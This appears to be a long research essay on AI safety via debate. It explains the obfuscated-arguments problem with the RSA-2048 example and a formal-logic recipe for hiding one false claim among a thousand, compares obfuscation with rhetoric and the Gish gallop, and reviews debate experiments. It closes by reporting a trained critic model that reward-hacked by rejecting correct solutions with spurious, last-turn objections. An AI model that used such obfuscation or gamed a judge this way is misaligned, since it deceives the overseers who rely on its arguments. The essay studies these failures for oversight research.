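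A judge who rejected every long argument that fails if a single step is wrong would also reject some honest arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is true, but the argument is so long and intricate that a few mistakes would ruin it. The dishonest debater says that it must contain mistakes but admits to not knowing where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very probably sound and another who says it very probably contains an error. The judge is unlikely to tell the two apart by checking a few steps, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one.

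Suppose an honest argument has 30 necessary steps, and the dishonest debater gives each step a 96% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. A judge who looks at one step must then decide whether it is nearly certain or only 96% likely. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each already had around 30 points with less than half of the reasoning spelled out, and the largest disagreement at any end point was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

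The honest debater could escape by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But this may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is, or may know it only from having seen many similar arguments, which is hard to prove to a judge. Under the 2019 rules, the judge gave unrefuted claims the benefit of the doubt, assuming that if the debate ended with no objection outstanding, there were no obvious objections to make. A judge who follows this rule will accept obfuscated arguments, but can't drop it without rejecting many sound ones.

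### The example of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Computers can quickly show that a number this size is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has smaller factors without knowing what they are.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. She reports the result of a test for primes and argues that the test is reliable by proving a certain lemma and showing that it implies the test always identifies numbers with such factors correctly. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. He picks a number *X* and claims that no smaller prime factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it, choosing *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater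 knows that at least one of them is false. But if she could reliably tell which, for any *X*, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor.

When she challenges one half, he splits it again. A factor can have around a thousand binary digits, so it takes roughly a thousand splits to get down to a single number. If she guesses each time, she has almost no chance of reaching a factor. The judge divides RSA-2048 by the final number and finds a remainder, so the dishonest debater wins. He can also make the same complaint about her proof, saying that one of its two steps is wrong but he doesn't know which.

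The example requires that nobody in the debate can factor RSA-2048, because a debater who knew a factor could name it. This is still a fair assumption, although public factoring records have advanced quickly. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit (896-bit) number that Weis factored with the AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, this was still the record on December 1, and RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work by the same method, though that figure is an extrapolation and could be well off. Rumors that a paper Anthropic published on November 30 had broken RSA were wrong, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. If someone did factor RSA-2048 by a faster version of the same method, the example would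 work just as well with a longer number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could probably explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then count the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as evidence for her, without counting her failure to find a factor as evidence for him. They think the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates had no such giveaway.

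### How to hide one error among a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would support the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater might say, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the subclaim, says that it implies the answer, and defends each statement by the same method. A version in formal logic makes it possible to count the errors.

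Let *F* be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, is 50% likely to be true, and asserts

*A* and *A* ⇒ *F*.

In logic, *A* ⇒ *F* ("if *A*, then *F*") is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The claims *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* together prove *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them must be false. If *A* is true, the false one is *A* ⇒ *F*, and otherwise it is *A*.

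To defend *A*, the debater picks another statement *B* that is 50% likely and asserts

*B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*.

In ordinary words, these say "*A* or not *B*" and "*A* or *B*," and together they prove *A*. If *A* is true, both are true. If *A* is false, one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. The debater defends *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way with a third statement, *C*. Of the four claims that result, exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be it:

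| What is actually the case | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true, *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

The awkward second claim in each pair keeps the number of errors at one, however many levels the debater adds. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false. If the debater had defended *A* more simply, by asserting *B* and *B* ⇒ *A*, then *B* might be false even when *A* is true, and each new level would introduce new errors. After ten levels, about a third of the claims would be false and the judge would soon find one.

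Ten levels produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, claims at the bottom. If the judge checks ten of them at random, the chance of missing the false one is 1 − 10/1,024, or about 99%. The judge would have to check 512 claims for an even chance of finding it. But a debater who knew whether *A* was true, and then whether the right statement at each of the next nine levels was true, could lead the judge to the error in ten steps. A debater who has to guess at every step has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

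Statements about the real world seldom suit the dishonest debater this well. The debater needs many subclaims that are about as likely to be true as false, that neither side can settle, and that do not contradict one another. A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate, pointed out that the error has to be spread over many end points. The reader thought that this is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, and that people may be able to tell when it is hard.

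Obfuscation is also easy in counting problems. Suppose Alice and Bob both know how many primes there are in some large range, but can only estimate the number in most parts of it. Alice claims eight too many. When she divides the range, she adds about four to her best estimate for each half, then about two for each quarter, then about one for each eighth. After 20 rounds of halving, there are about a million pieces and only about eight errors among them. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to choose a half at random each time, and he will almost certainly end up challenging a correct count. Barnes and colleagues described this strategy in their account of the 2019 debates, a year before the obfuscated arguments problem got its name.

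### Why the expert's own reasons may not help

An honest debater who cannot refute the other side's argument may still have excellent reasons for the right answer. Barnes and Christiano think these reasons often cannot be put into a form the judge can check. They believe experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, a step-by-step argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson.

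Experts have concepts that make their arguments short. Without these concepts, an expert may need a very long argument in an unfamiliar form, and may not be able to spot mistakes in it. Experts also often trust a concept because it has worked for them many times, and have never derived it from anything simpler.

Barnes's argument about the pipes, that unequal jets would make a perpetual motion machine possible, takes one sentence and would convince a physicist. But it does not identify the wrong step in the argument from Bernoulli's principle. The judge might find the perpetual motion argument simpler and side with it anyway. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because the judge would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other. They expected that to work badly in fields the judge doesn't understand, and had hoped to avoid it by narrowing the dispute to one small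 claim.

An expert may also sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to show it. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that she might find an argument in mechanics fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler than the alternatives, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looks like in quantum physics. A judge who knows no mechanics would likewise have no idea what a reasonable argument about the pipes looks like. The judge also cannot catch the dishonest debater by asking whether the argument reflects how they reached their answer, because an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from their own thinking too.

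AI systems may have this problem too, since they learn a great deal from patterns in data. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, it could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the training data and on the second half, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule did on each example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that a model could answer a question in a few steps, while an argument for the answer that people could check would be about as long as the model's entire training data.

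### What debaters with limited computation can establish

In theory, cross-examination expanded the class of problems that debaters with unlimited computation could settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which contains problems where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. This raised hopes that debate could reward the right answer whenever a person could understand each step of some argument for it, even if the whole argument was too long to write down.

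Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a written proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices that leave a small chance of error. PSPACE contains every problem in MA and, most complexity theorists believe, many more.

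If an argument is small enough for the debaters to search for mistakes, they could also write it all out and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step. If it is much larger, a mistake may go unnoticed, and the judge has no good reason to trust the argument. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, so it can't handle problems beyond the complexity class MA.

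A long argument can still be trusted if its conclusion fails only when many of its steps are wrong, because checking a random sample of steps is then enough. Suppose the conclusion of the argument with 1,024 claims were false only if at least 10% of the claims were false. With 10% false, ten random checks would find a false claim about 65% of the time, and 50 checks would do so more than 99% of the time.

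Debate can therefore still save the *judge* a lot of work. It may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, as long as those arguments are small compared with the computation used to train the debaters. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments this small or this robust. They had no solution in 2020, though researchers have since proposed debate rules that avoid the problem under certain conditions.

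### How good the evidence is

The constructions with prime factors and formal logic show that obfuscated arguments are possible. The evidence on whether they are common in ordinary subjects comes from the physics debates, and it is thin. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, but gave no figures for how often arguments like these misled judges.

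A reader pointed out that in the ball example, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as would anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and the answer was "Not systematically." Another physicist of similar ability might therefore have found some of these flaws quickly, in which case the examples would show only that these particular debaters were stuck.

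In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. They had come up with a number of such arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them. She did not think that other people should necessarily be convinced, but she was pessimistic herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the experiments, and they take this as a sign that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. That description fits the argument about the pipes, which came up during a debate. But the researchers built the later examples on purpose, and a few cases are weak evidence of how often debaters would use the strategy unprompted. Barnes and Christiano were less sure that obfuscation helps a dishonest debater in free-form debates,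 where the debater can already be vague, change the subject or misinterpret the other side.

Experiments with people could also understate the danger. People may not be naturally good at making obfuscated arguments, while AI systems might be able to learn how, a worry raised in the replies to readers' questions.

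## The arguments that the two are one failure, and that they are not

When a council believes a coached geologist, or a judge believes an obfuscated argument, they conclude that one side's points had no good answer because none was given. This could be one mistake in two settings, or two different mistakes that look alike to the judge. No published work seems to compare the two problems directly, so the arguments below still need to be tested and do not represent established schools of thought.

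### The case for one failure

In Goldman's example, the losing expert "never manages to offer a rebuttal" to the winner's evidence. Under the 2019 debate rules, the judge gave unrefuted claims the benefit of the doubt. In both cases, the judge reasons that the opponent would have pointed out any flaw in the argument, which is good reasoning only if opponents can usually find and explain such flaws.

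The likelihood ratio here is how often an argument goes unanswered when its conclusion is true, divided by how often it goes unanswered when its conclusion is false. Suppose the honest debater may challenge ten of the 1,024 claims in the obfuscated argument from formal logic. A sound argument of that size would survive every time, and the flawed one survives 99% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.01. A judge who started out 50% confident in the conclusion should move to 50.2%. Carol's win after coaching had a ratio of 1.08 for her being the better expert, which works out at about 1.05 for her being right. Both ratios are so close to 1 that the judge learns almost nothing about the answer from either debate.

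A judge who sets mere debating skill aside, as Goldman does, is somewhat safer from coached witnesses but no safer from obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater really does fail to rebut them. In the debate about the pipes, Barnes failed because she could not find the mistake, not because she was slow or awkward. Obfuscation therefore undermines the part of Goldman's account that remains once the judge ignores polish.

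Goldman could reply that a judge who knows the debaters are two copies of one network would not infer that either is the better expert. The indirect route then gives no answer, which is better than a wrong one. But this reply works only if the judge knows that the two sides are equals. A juror who watches one scientist fail to answer another usually doesn't know that, and will probably take the obfuscated argument as a sign of superior knowledge.

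### The Gish gallop

The Gish gallop is a familiar case from human debate in which making claims takes less effort than refuting them. It is named after Duane Gish, the leading debater of the Institute for Creation Research. According to the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE), its founding executive director, Eugenie Scott, coined the term. She uses it for pouring out claims, accurate or not, that the opponent has "no possibility of refuting in the time available."

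Scott (1994) wrote in *Debates and the Globetrotters* that well-prepared supporters of evolution do beat creationists on stage, but rarely. Talk.Origins Archive's *Debating Creationists* summarizes some of her reasons. Creationists usually fill the audience with supporters who don't know enough biology to follow the other side, and evolution is hard to explain in a short debate. Creationists also make many simple, convincing-sounding arguments that take a long time to refute. The partisan audience is much like the ignorant assembly in the *Gorgias*, while the use of arguments that take so long to refute is closer to obfuscation.

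Suppose a speaker makes a claim every 15 seconds for ten minutes, and each of the 40 claims takes two minutes to refute. In a ten-minute reply, the opponent can refute only five, and a judge who counts replies will think the galloper has won. A column in Scientific American describes Donald Trump's performance in the June 2024 presidential debate in these terms, saying that Joe Biden was at a disadvantage in answering even some of the claims. The columnist advises scientists to avoid staged debates.

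Unlike an obfuscated argument, a gallop has errors that someone with enough time can find. A biologist could go through the 40 claims in an afternoon and explain what is wrong with each false one. The errors are also likely to be common. If half the claims are false, a judge who checks five at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim. And the 2019 rule that each round deals with a single dispute should stop a gallop almost completely, because the opponent needs to name only one claim that they can show to be false. That rule doesn't help against the argument with 1,024 claims, because the opponent doesn't know which one to name. So an argument isn't obfuscated just because refuting it takes much more effort than making it.

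### The case for two failures

The worry about rhetoric depends on one side being better at arguing than the other. Gorgias beats the doctor because he is the better speaker, and he would lose this advantage against an equally good speaker. Obfuscation can happen even when the sides are equally skilled, since Barnes argued both sides of the question about the pipes herself and still got stuck.

The gap may exist even between equally skilled speakers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that debate can succeed only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human cognitive biases make this uncertain. If the judge already leans towards the false answer, or the true one takes longer to explain, the speaker defending the true answer may do worse. But this still depends on how people receive arguments, and a different audience, such as the doctors in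 the *Gorgias*, could change the result.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looks at this kind of influence in AI debates about courtroom cases. The researchers specified ways of presenting a case that differ from a plain baseline. One speaker keeps returning to a fact from the opening, making it the judge's reference point. Another uses jargon, describing a witness's testimony as containing "a localized temporal inconsistency." A third makes the same overall argument at greater length, with more supporting detail. All of these could mislead a judge, but none keeps the opponent from seeing what is wrong with the argument.

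The structure of an argument can by itself determine how hard an error is to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example in which both sides agree that a claim is true if most of the papers in a field correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim when no more than 49 do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a 26% chance of catching her by checking one at random, and he will almost certainly catch her by checking ten. If she instead says that 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and ten random checks give Bob a 20% chance of finding it. Claiming a smaller majority makes Alice's lie harder to find, even though the speakers, the audience and the subject are the same.

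The theory of debate provides another argument that the two failures are distinct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that all earlier theoretical work treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that gives debaters a fixed answer to each question. Because the answers are fixed, rhetoric cannot affect them. Obfuscated arguments can still arise in this model, so the two problems cannot be strictly the same.

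This argument shows that one failure can occur without the other in theory, though perhaps not that this often happens in practice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) says that researchers need to better understand how abstract models of debate correspond to real debates. There is a human parallel, however, in the incorrect proofs Barnes and Christiano mention, which people believed for years. The audiences for these proofs presumably included mathematicians, who are knowledgeable. The parallel is imperfect because those mathematicians thought the proofs were correct, whereas debaters facing an obfuscated argument know that its conclusion is false.

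Researchers already treat the problems as separate tasks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a "solution to obfuscated arguments" and "good human input" as different conditions that debate must meet to reward the behavior people want. This is only weak evidence that the problems have different causes, since a team might divide a single problem to make it manageable.

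The two problems may also end differently, because a better speaker wins but an obfuscated argument may only produce a stalemate. If each debater says the other's argument about the pipes must contain a mistake, but neither can point to it, the judge might reasonably stay undecided. Whether the dishonest debater then wins depends on how the rules settle ties. Under the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, the unrefuted argument wins. If the judge tosses a coin instead, the dishonest debater wins half the time. Even this is bad for training, because a system that does equally well by lying has no incentive to tell the truth.

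### A middle view

On a third view, both problems break the link between winning an argument and being right, but for different reasons. This view is of little use unless it identifies where the link breaks in each case, since the general description also fits a debate whose judge has taken a bribe.

For a debate to expose a false conclusion, two things have to happen. The opponent must find the flaw, with probability *f*, and then get the judge to see it, with probability *g*. If nobody ever manages to make a true conclusion look refuted, the likelihood ratio for an unrefuted argument is

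1 / (1 − *fg*).

The table uses invented values and assumes that the judge starts at 50%.

| | Opponent finds the flaw (*f*) | Judge sees it (*g*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unrefuted conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate works | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 84% |
| Opponent can't get the point across | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Obfuscated argument | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 52% |

The case for one failure relies on the last two rows having the same ratio. A judge who sees only that nobody refuted the argument cannot tell the two rows apart. But the debate in the middle row works if the opponent learns to explain things well and *g* rises to 0.9, while raising *g* in the bottom row, even to 1, leaves the ratio at about 1.1.

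The Gish gallop belongs mainly in the middle row, although it resembles obfuscation. The biologist knows what is wrong with most of the claims but runs out of time to say it. Some of the difficulty may lie in *f*, though, if the galloper brings up a fossil the biologist has never heard of.

The table assumes that true conclusions never look refuted, but a good speaker can attack sound arguments as well as defend bad ones. If the judge wrongly thinks a true conclusion has been refuted 30% of the time, the ratio in the middle row falls to 0.7/0.91, or about 0.77. A false conclusion is then more likely than a true one to go unrefuted. If obfuscation only stops the judge from finding flaws, the ratio can't fall below 1. This fits the observation that rhetoric can make the wrong side win, while obfuscation may produce only a stalemate. A judge who knows how much better one side argues can correct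 for it by leaning towards the loser, as with the orator and the doctor. Knowing that an argument is obfuscated also helps, but a judge who could recognize obfuscation would already have solved much of the problem.

### Four cases

The views can be compared by varying two things, whether the dishonest side argues better and whether anyone can find the flaw.

| | The honest side can find the flaw | Neither side can find the flaw |
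|---|---|---|
| The dishonest side argues better | An orator against a doctor | A coached witness with an obfuscated argument |
| The two sides argue equally well | Counting the primes below 100 | The two pipes |

The two problems are not strictly one, because each can occur without the other. The doctor may know exactly what is wrong with the orator's advice and still lose, while in the debate about the pipes nobody had an advantage as a speaker. The case for one failure holds only as a claim about the judge. The prime-counting game alone gives the judge good reason to trust the result. In the other three cases, the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted and may not know why.

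It is not always clear which case a real debate belongs to. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, reasons failed to help listeners with the hard math problems. Either the honest expert could not find the other's error or the listeners could not follow the explanation, and the listeners' earnings are not enough to tell which.

The coached witness with an obfuscated argument is the most worrying case, and AI training could plausibly produce it, since rewarding a system for winning encourages it both to speak well and to hide its errors. With *f* and *g* both at 0.1, the ratio is 1.01. Raising only one of them to 0.9 increases the ratio to just 1.1. Someone who tried one remedy at a time would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that neither works.

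The difference between the table's columns is also a matter of degree, because whether someone *can* find a flaw depends on how much time and computing power they have. Checking forty claims may take an afternoon and checking 1,024 may take weeks, but nobody has factored RSA-2048. This somewhat supports the view that the two are one failure, since no sharp line separates an argument that is tedious to refute from one that is practically impossible to refute.

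### Four remedies

If the problems have different causes, they should respond to different remedies. On the whole they do.

| Remedy | Better speaker, flaw can be found | Equal speakers, flaw cannot be found |
|---|---|---|
| An equally skilled opponent | Largely cures it | Doesn't cure it |
| A judge trained to assess arguments | Helps | Doesn't cure it |
| More time | Cures the gallop, otherwise uncertain | Works only for small arguments |
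| More computation for the honest side | Helps little | Cures mild cases |

A skilled speaker has no advantage over an equally skilled opponent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion and deception by language models, says that debate as a defense against deception depends on the assumption that "a good guy with an LLM" can counter deceptive content. As partial support, it cites the experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after a consultancy with one. The assumption fails for obfuscated arguments.

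The opponent may still help by making a separate case for the other answer, such as the argument from perpetual motion. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge was more accurate with an ensemble of consultancies than with a single one, although consultants have no opponent to refute. So part of the benefit of debate may come from the judge hearing more than one case.

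Training the judge should help against jargon, padding and other problems of presentation. The benefit of debate does seem to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people benefited from debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, while weaker AI judges didn't. Less confident judges benefited more. A judge could also learn the subject, but one who knew as much as the debaters would know the answer without the debate.

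Obfuscation remains a problem even for a judge who makes almost no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each further check makes a reviewer more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

Suppose a judge checks 50 of the 1,024 claims and rejects the whole argument if any check fails. The judge always recognizes the false claim when checking it, but wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Training then reduces that error rate to 0.1%.

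| | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts the obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 58% |
| After training | 95% | 90% |

Training makes the judge much less likely to reject sound arguments, but also much more likely to accept the obfuscated one, which the untrained judge had rejected mostly by mistake. Real judges may well do worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

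More time would cure the Gish gallop, provided that the audience stayed.

Extra time helps less against a speaker who is charming but has weak evidence, because it gives the orator longer to charm as well as giving the doctor longer to explain. In the 2019 experiments, free-form debates stayed unreliable even when judges spent about an hour on them.

Extra time helps against obfuscation only while the argument is small. The debaters could eventually check all 1,024 claims, but if the dishonest debater adds ten more levels, there are more than a million. Each level adds only one exchange to the debate but doubles the number of claims that could contain the error.

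Giving the honest side more computation addresses the cause of obfuscation directly. A reply to a reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak forms of obfuscation are common in tasks such as finding the best example of something. Alice offers the best one she has found, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate if he has more resources. In the prime factor example he probably can't, because there is an enormous gap between finding nothing and finding a factor.

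Nobody knows which side is honest, so the reply proposes giving each side more resources in turn and checking whether the answer changes. An answer that holds up against a better-equipped opponent deserves more trust. This may not work if the debaters can spend the extra resources on persuasion, because the better-equipped side might then win whichever answer it defends.

### Where the views part

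The two views differ on what should happen when both sides get better at arguing. If there are two failures, greater skill should help judges reach the truth where flaws can be found, because the honest side gets better at exposing them. It could do harm where flaws can't be found, because the dishonest side gets better at hiding them. If there is one failure, skill should have much the same effect in both cases. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI debaters, but less accurate with skilled human consultants, who argue alone, than with weak AI ones. It is unclear whether the debate result would hold on questions where neither debater can find the flaw.

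The two views also differ on how much rules can repair. The 2019 rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity but not obfuscation, which suggests two failures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proposed a debate in which the side defending an argument loses if neither side can locate a flaw in the other's probability estimates. Some true arguments also lose under this rule, if they depend too delicately on their individual steps. If such a rule works without making judges harder to charm, that also favors two failures. But perhaps the best point in favor of a single failure is that the idea behind the rule, that an argument earns no credit merely because nobody refuted it, would also have protected the council from the coached geologist.

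Finally, the judge could rely on evidence from outside the argument instead of the argument itself. Credentials, track records and interests can help the judge tell a real expert from a coached one, but not one copy of a network from another. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trustworthy AI agents must show competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct. Such evidence could show whether a system is generally reliable, but not which of two identical systems is right this time. Evidence about the answer itself could show that. The judge could settle the dispute about the pipes by building them and turning on the water, even if nobody ever found the mistake in the argument from Bernoulli's principle.

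## Whether more skilled debaters lead judges to the truth

If skill at arguing helps the honest side more than the dishonest side, rhetoric is less of a worry, because judges should become more accurate as debaters improve, even without understanding everything the debaters say. Experiments since 2023 give this some support, mainly when debaters face an opponent and can show the judge evidence. But models trained to win debates have also learned to bully the judge.

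### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The early encouraging results came from one kind of task, in which debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a question on it before a judge who had not read it. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine. Michael and colleagues used this design with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and found the advantage over consultancy mentioned earlier.

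Michael and colleagues' analysis of the judges' mistakes suggested that more skill would widen the gap between debate and consultancy. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better adviser would do more often. They call this "obfuscating," but it differs from an obfuscated argument because the adviser knew where the evidence was.

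Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the debaters' skill directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main experiments, a language model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
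|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also held a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths. Every model did better when it defended the correct answer, and the more persuasive models gained the most from doing so. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate with persuasive models than with unpersuasive ones. But with a lone adviser, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

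With human judges, the debater with the right answer won 88% of the time, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, in favor of the winner being right. The ratio for Carol's win without coaching was only about 1.4. Some of the difference comes from the judges' own guesses, since they did somewhat better than chance without help, but most of it comes from the debate.

The software that checked quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story. In Goldman's terms, the software let the judge check some statements that would otherwise have been esoteric, but a town council listening to a geologist has no comparable tool.

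*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a small model to win debates about the same kind of story. After training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. A model trained as a lone adviser quoted less and repeated itself more, and the judge became no more accurate.

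Answering the opponent seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two advisers' cases side by side, although neither adviser had seen the other's case. The judge seems to have learned mostly from comparing the two sides' evidence. This is awkward for Goldman's idea of dialectical superiority, which depends on how the two sides answer each other.

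### When nothing is hidden from the judge

An expert adviser's advantage over a judge usually goes beyond having read a document the judge hasn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Across nine tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But on the tasks with no hidden text, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone.

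Debaters still found it easier to defend the correct answer, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with their skill. Khan and colleagues' result may therefore be due in large part to the story being hidden from the judge, because a judge who depends on the debaters for evidence can gain more when they get better at finding it.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported larger gains without hidden text. In their experiments, one model (the solver) wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended it. Another copy of the model (the critic) read the solution, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

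The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and weight correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 0.77 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
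| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized its objections instead of checking them.

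This resembles Goldman's distinction between direct and indirect justification. Suppose the critic says a program fails when the input list is empty. A judge who works through the program with an empty list gains direct justification for rejecting it, while one who only notes that the critic disagrees is relying on the critic's authority. Relying on authority in this way is arguably worse than Goldman's indirect justification, which at least requires the judge to consider how well each side argued.

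But even the judges who checked may have relied heavily on the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so copying all of the critic's verdicts would have worked about as well. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up from June 2026, found that the stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably often accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, although they had told it to check.

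Copying a better-informed critic is sensible as long as the critic is trying to be right. In these experiments the critic was free to agree with the solver, so it had no particular reason to mislead the judge. Michael objected in a comment that this was not adversarial debate and that the adversarial case was what mattered. The objection seems right if the question is whether a judge can cope with a critic who lies skillfully.

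The follow-up also added math problems, which brought the number of successful pairings to five out of eight. One of the new successes was with the gpt-oss judge, which scored 0.75 on math when it saw only the solution, 0.68 after the solver had defended it at length, and 0.75 after a debate. The critic therefore seems mainly to have undone the damage from the solver's speeches. As in the earlier training study, rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

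### What models learn when winning is the reward

Picking the best of 16 drafts is a weaker way to improve a debater than training, which can teach a model tactics it would almost never have tried at first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that Wells and colleagues published a month earlier. A model learned both to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions, and a weaker model judged the result. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

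In early runs, the critic declared every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the debate had extra turns, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The rules made this behavior likely because the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and always spoke last.

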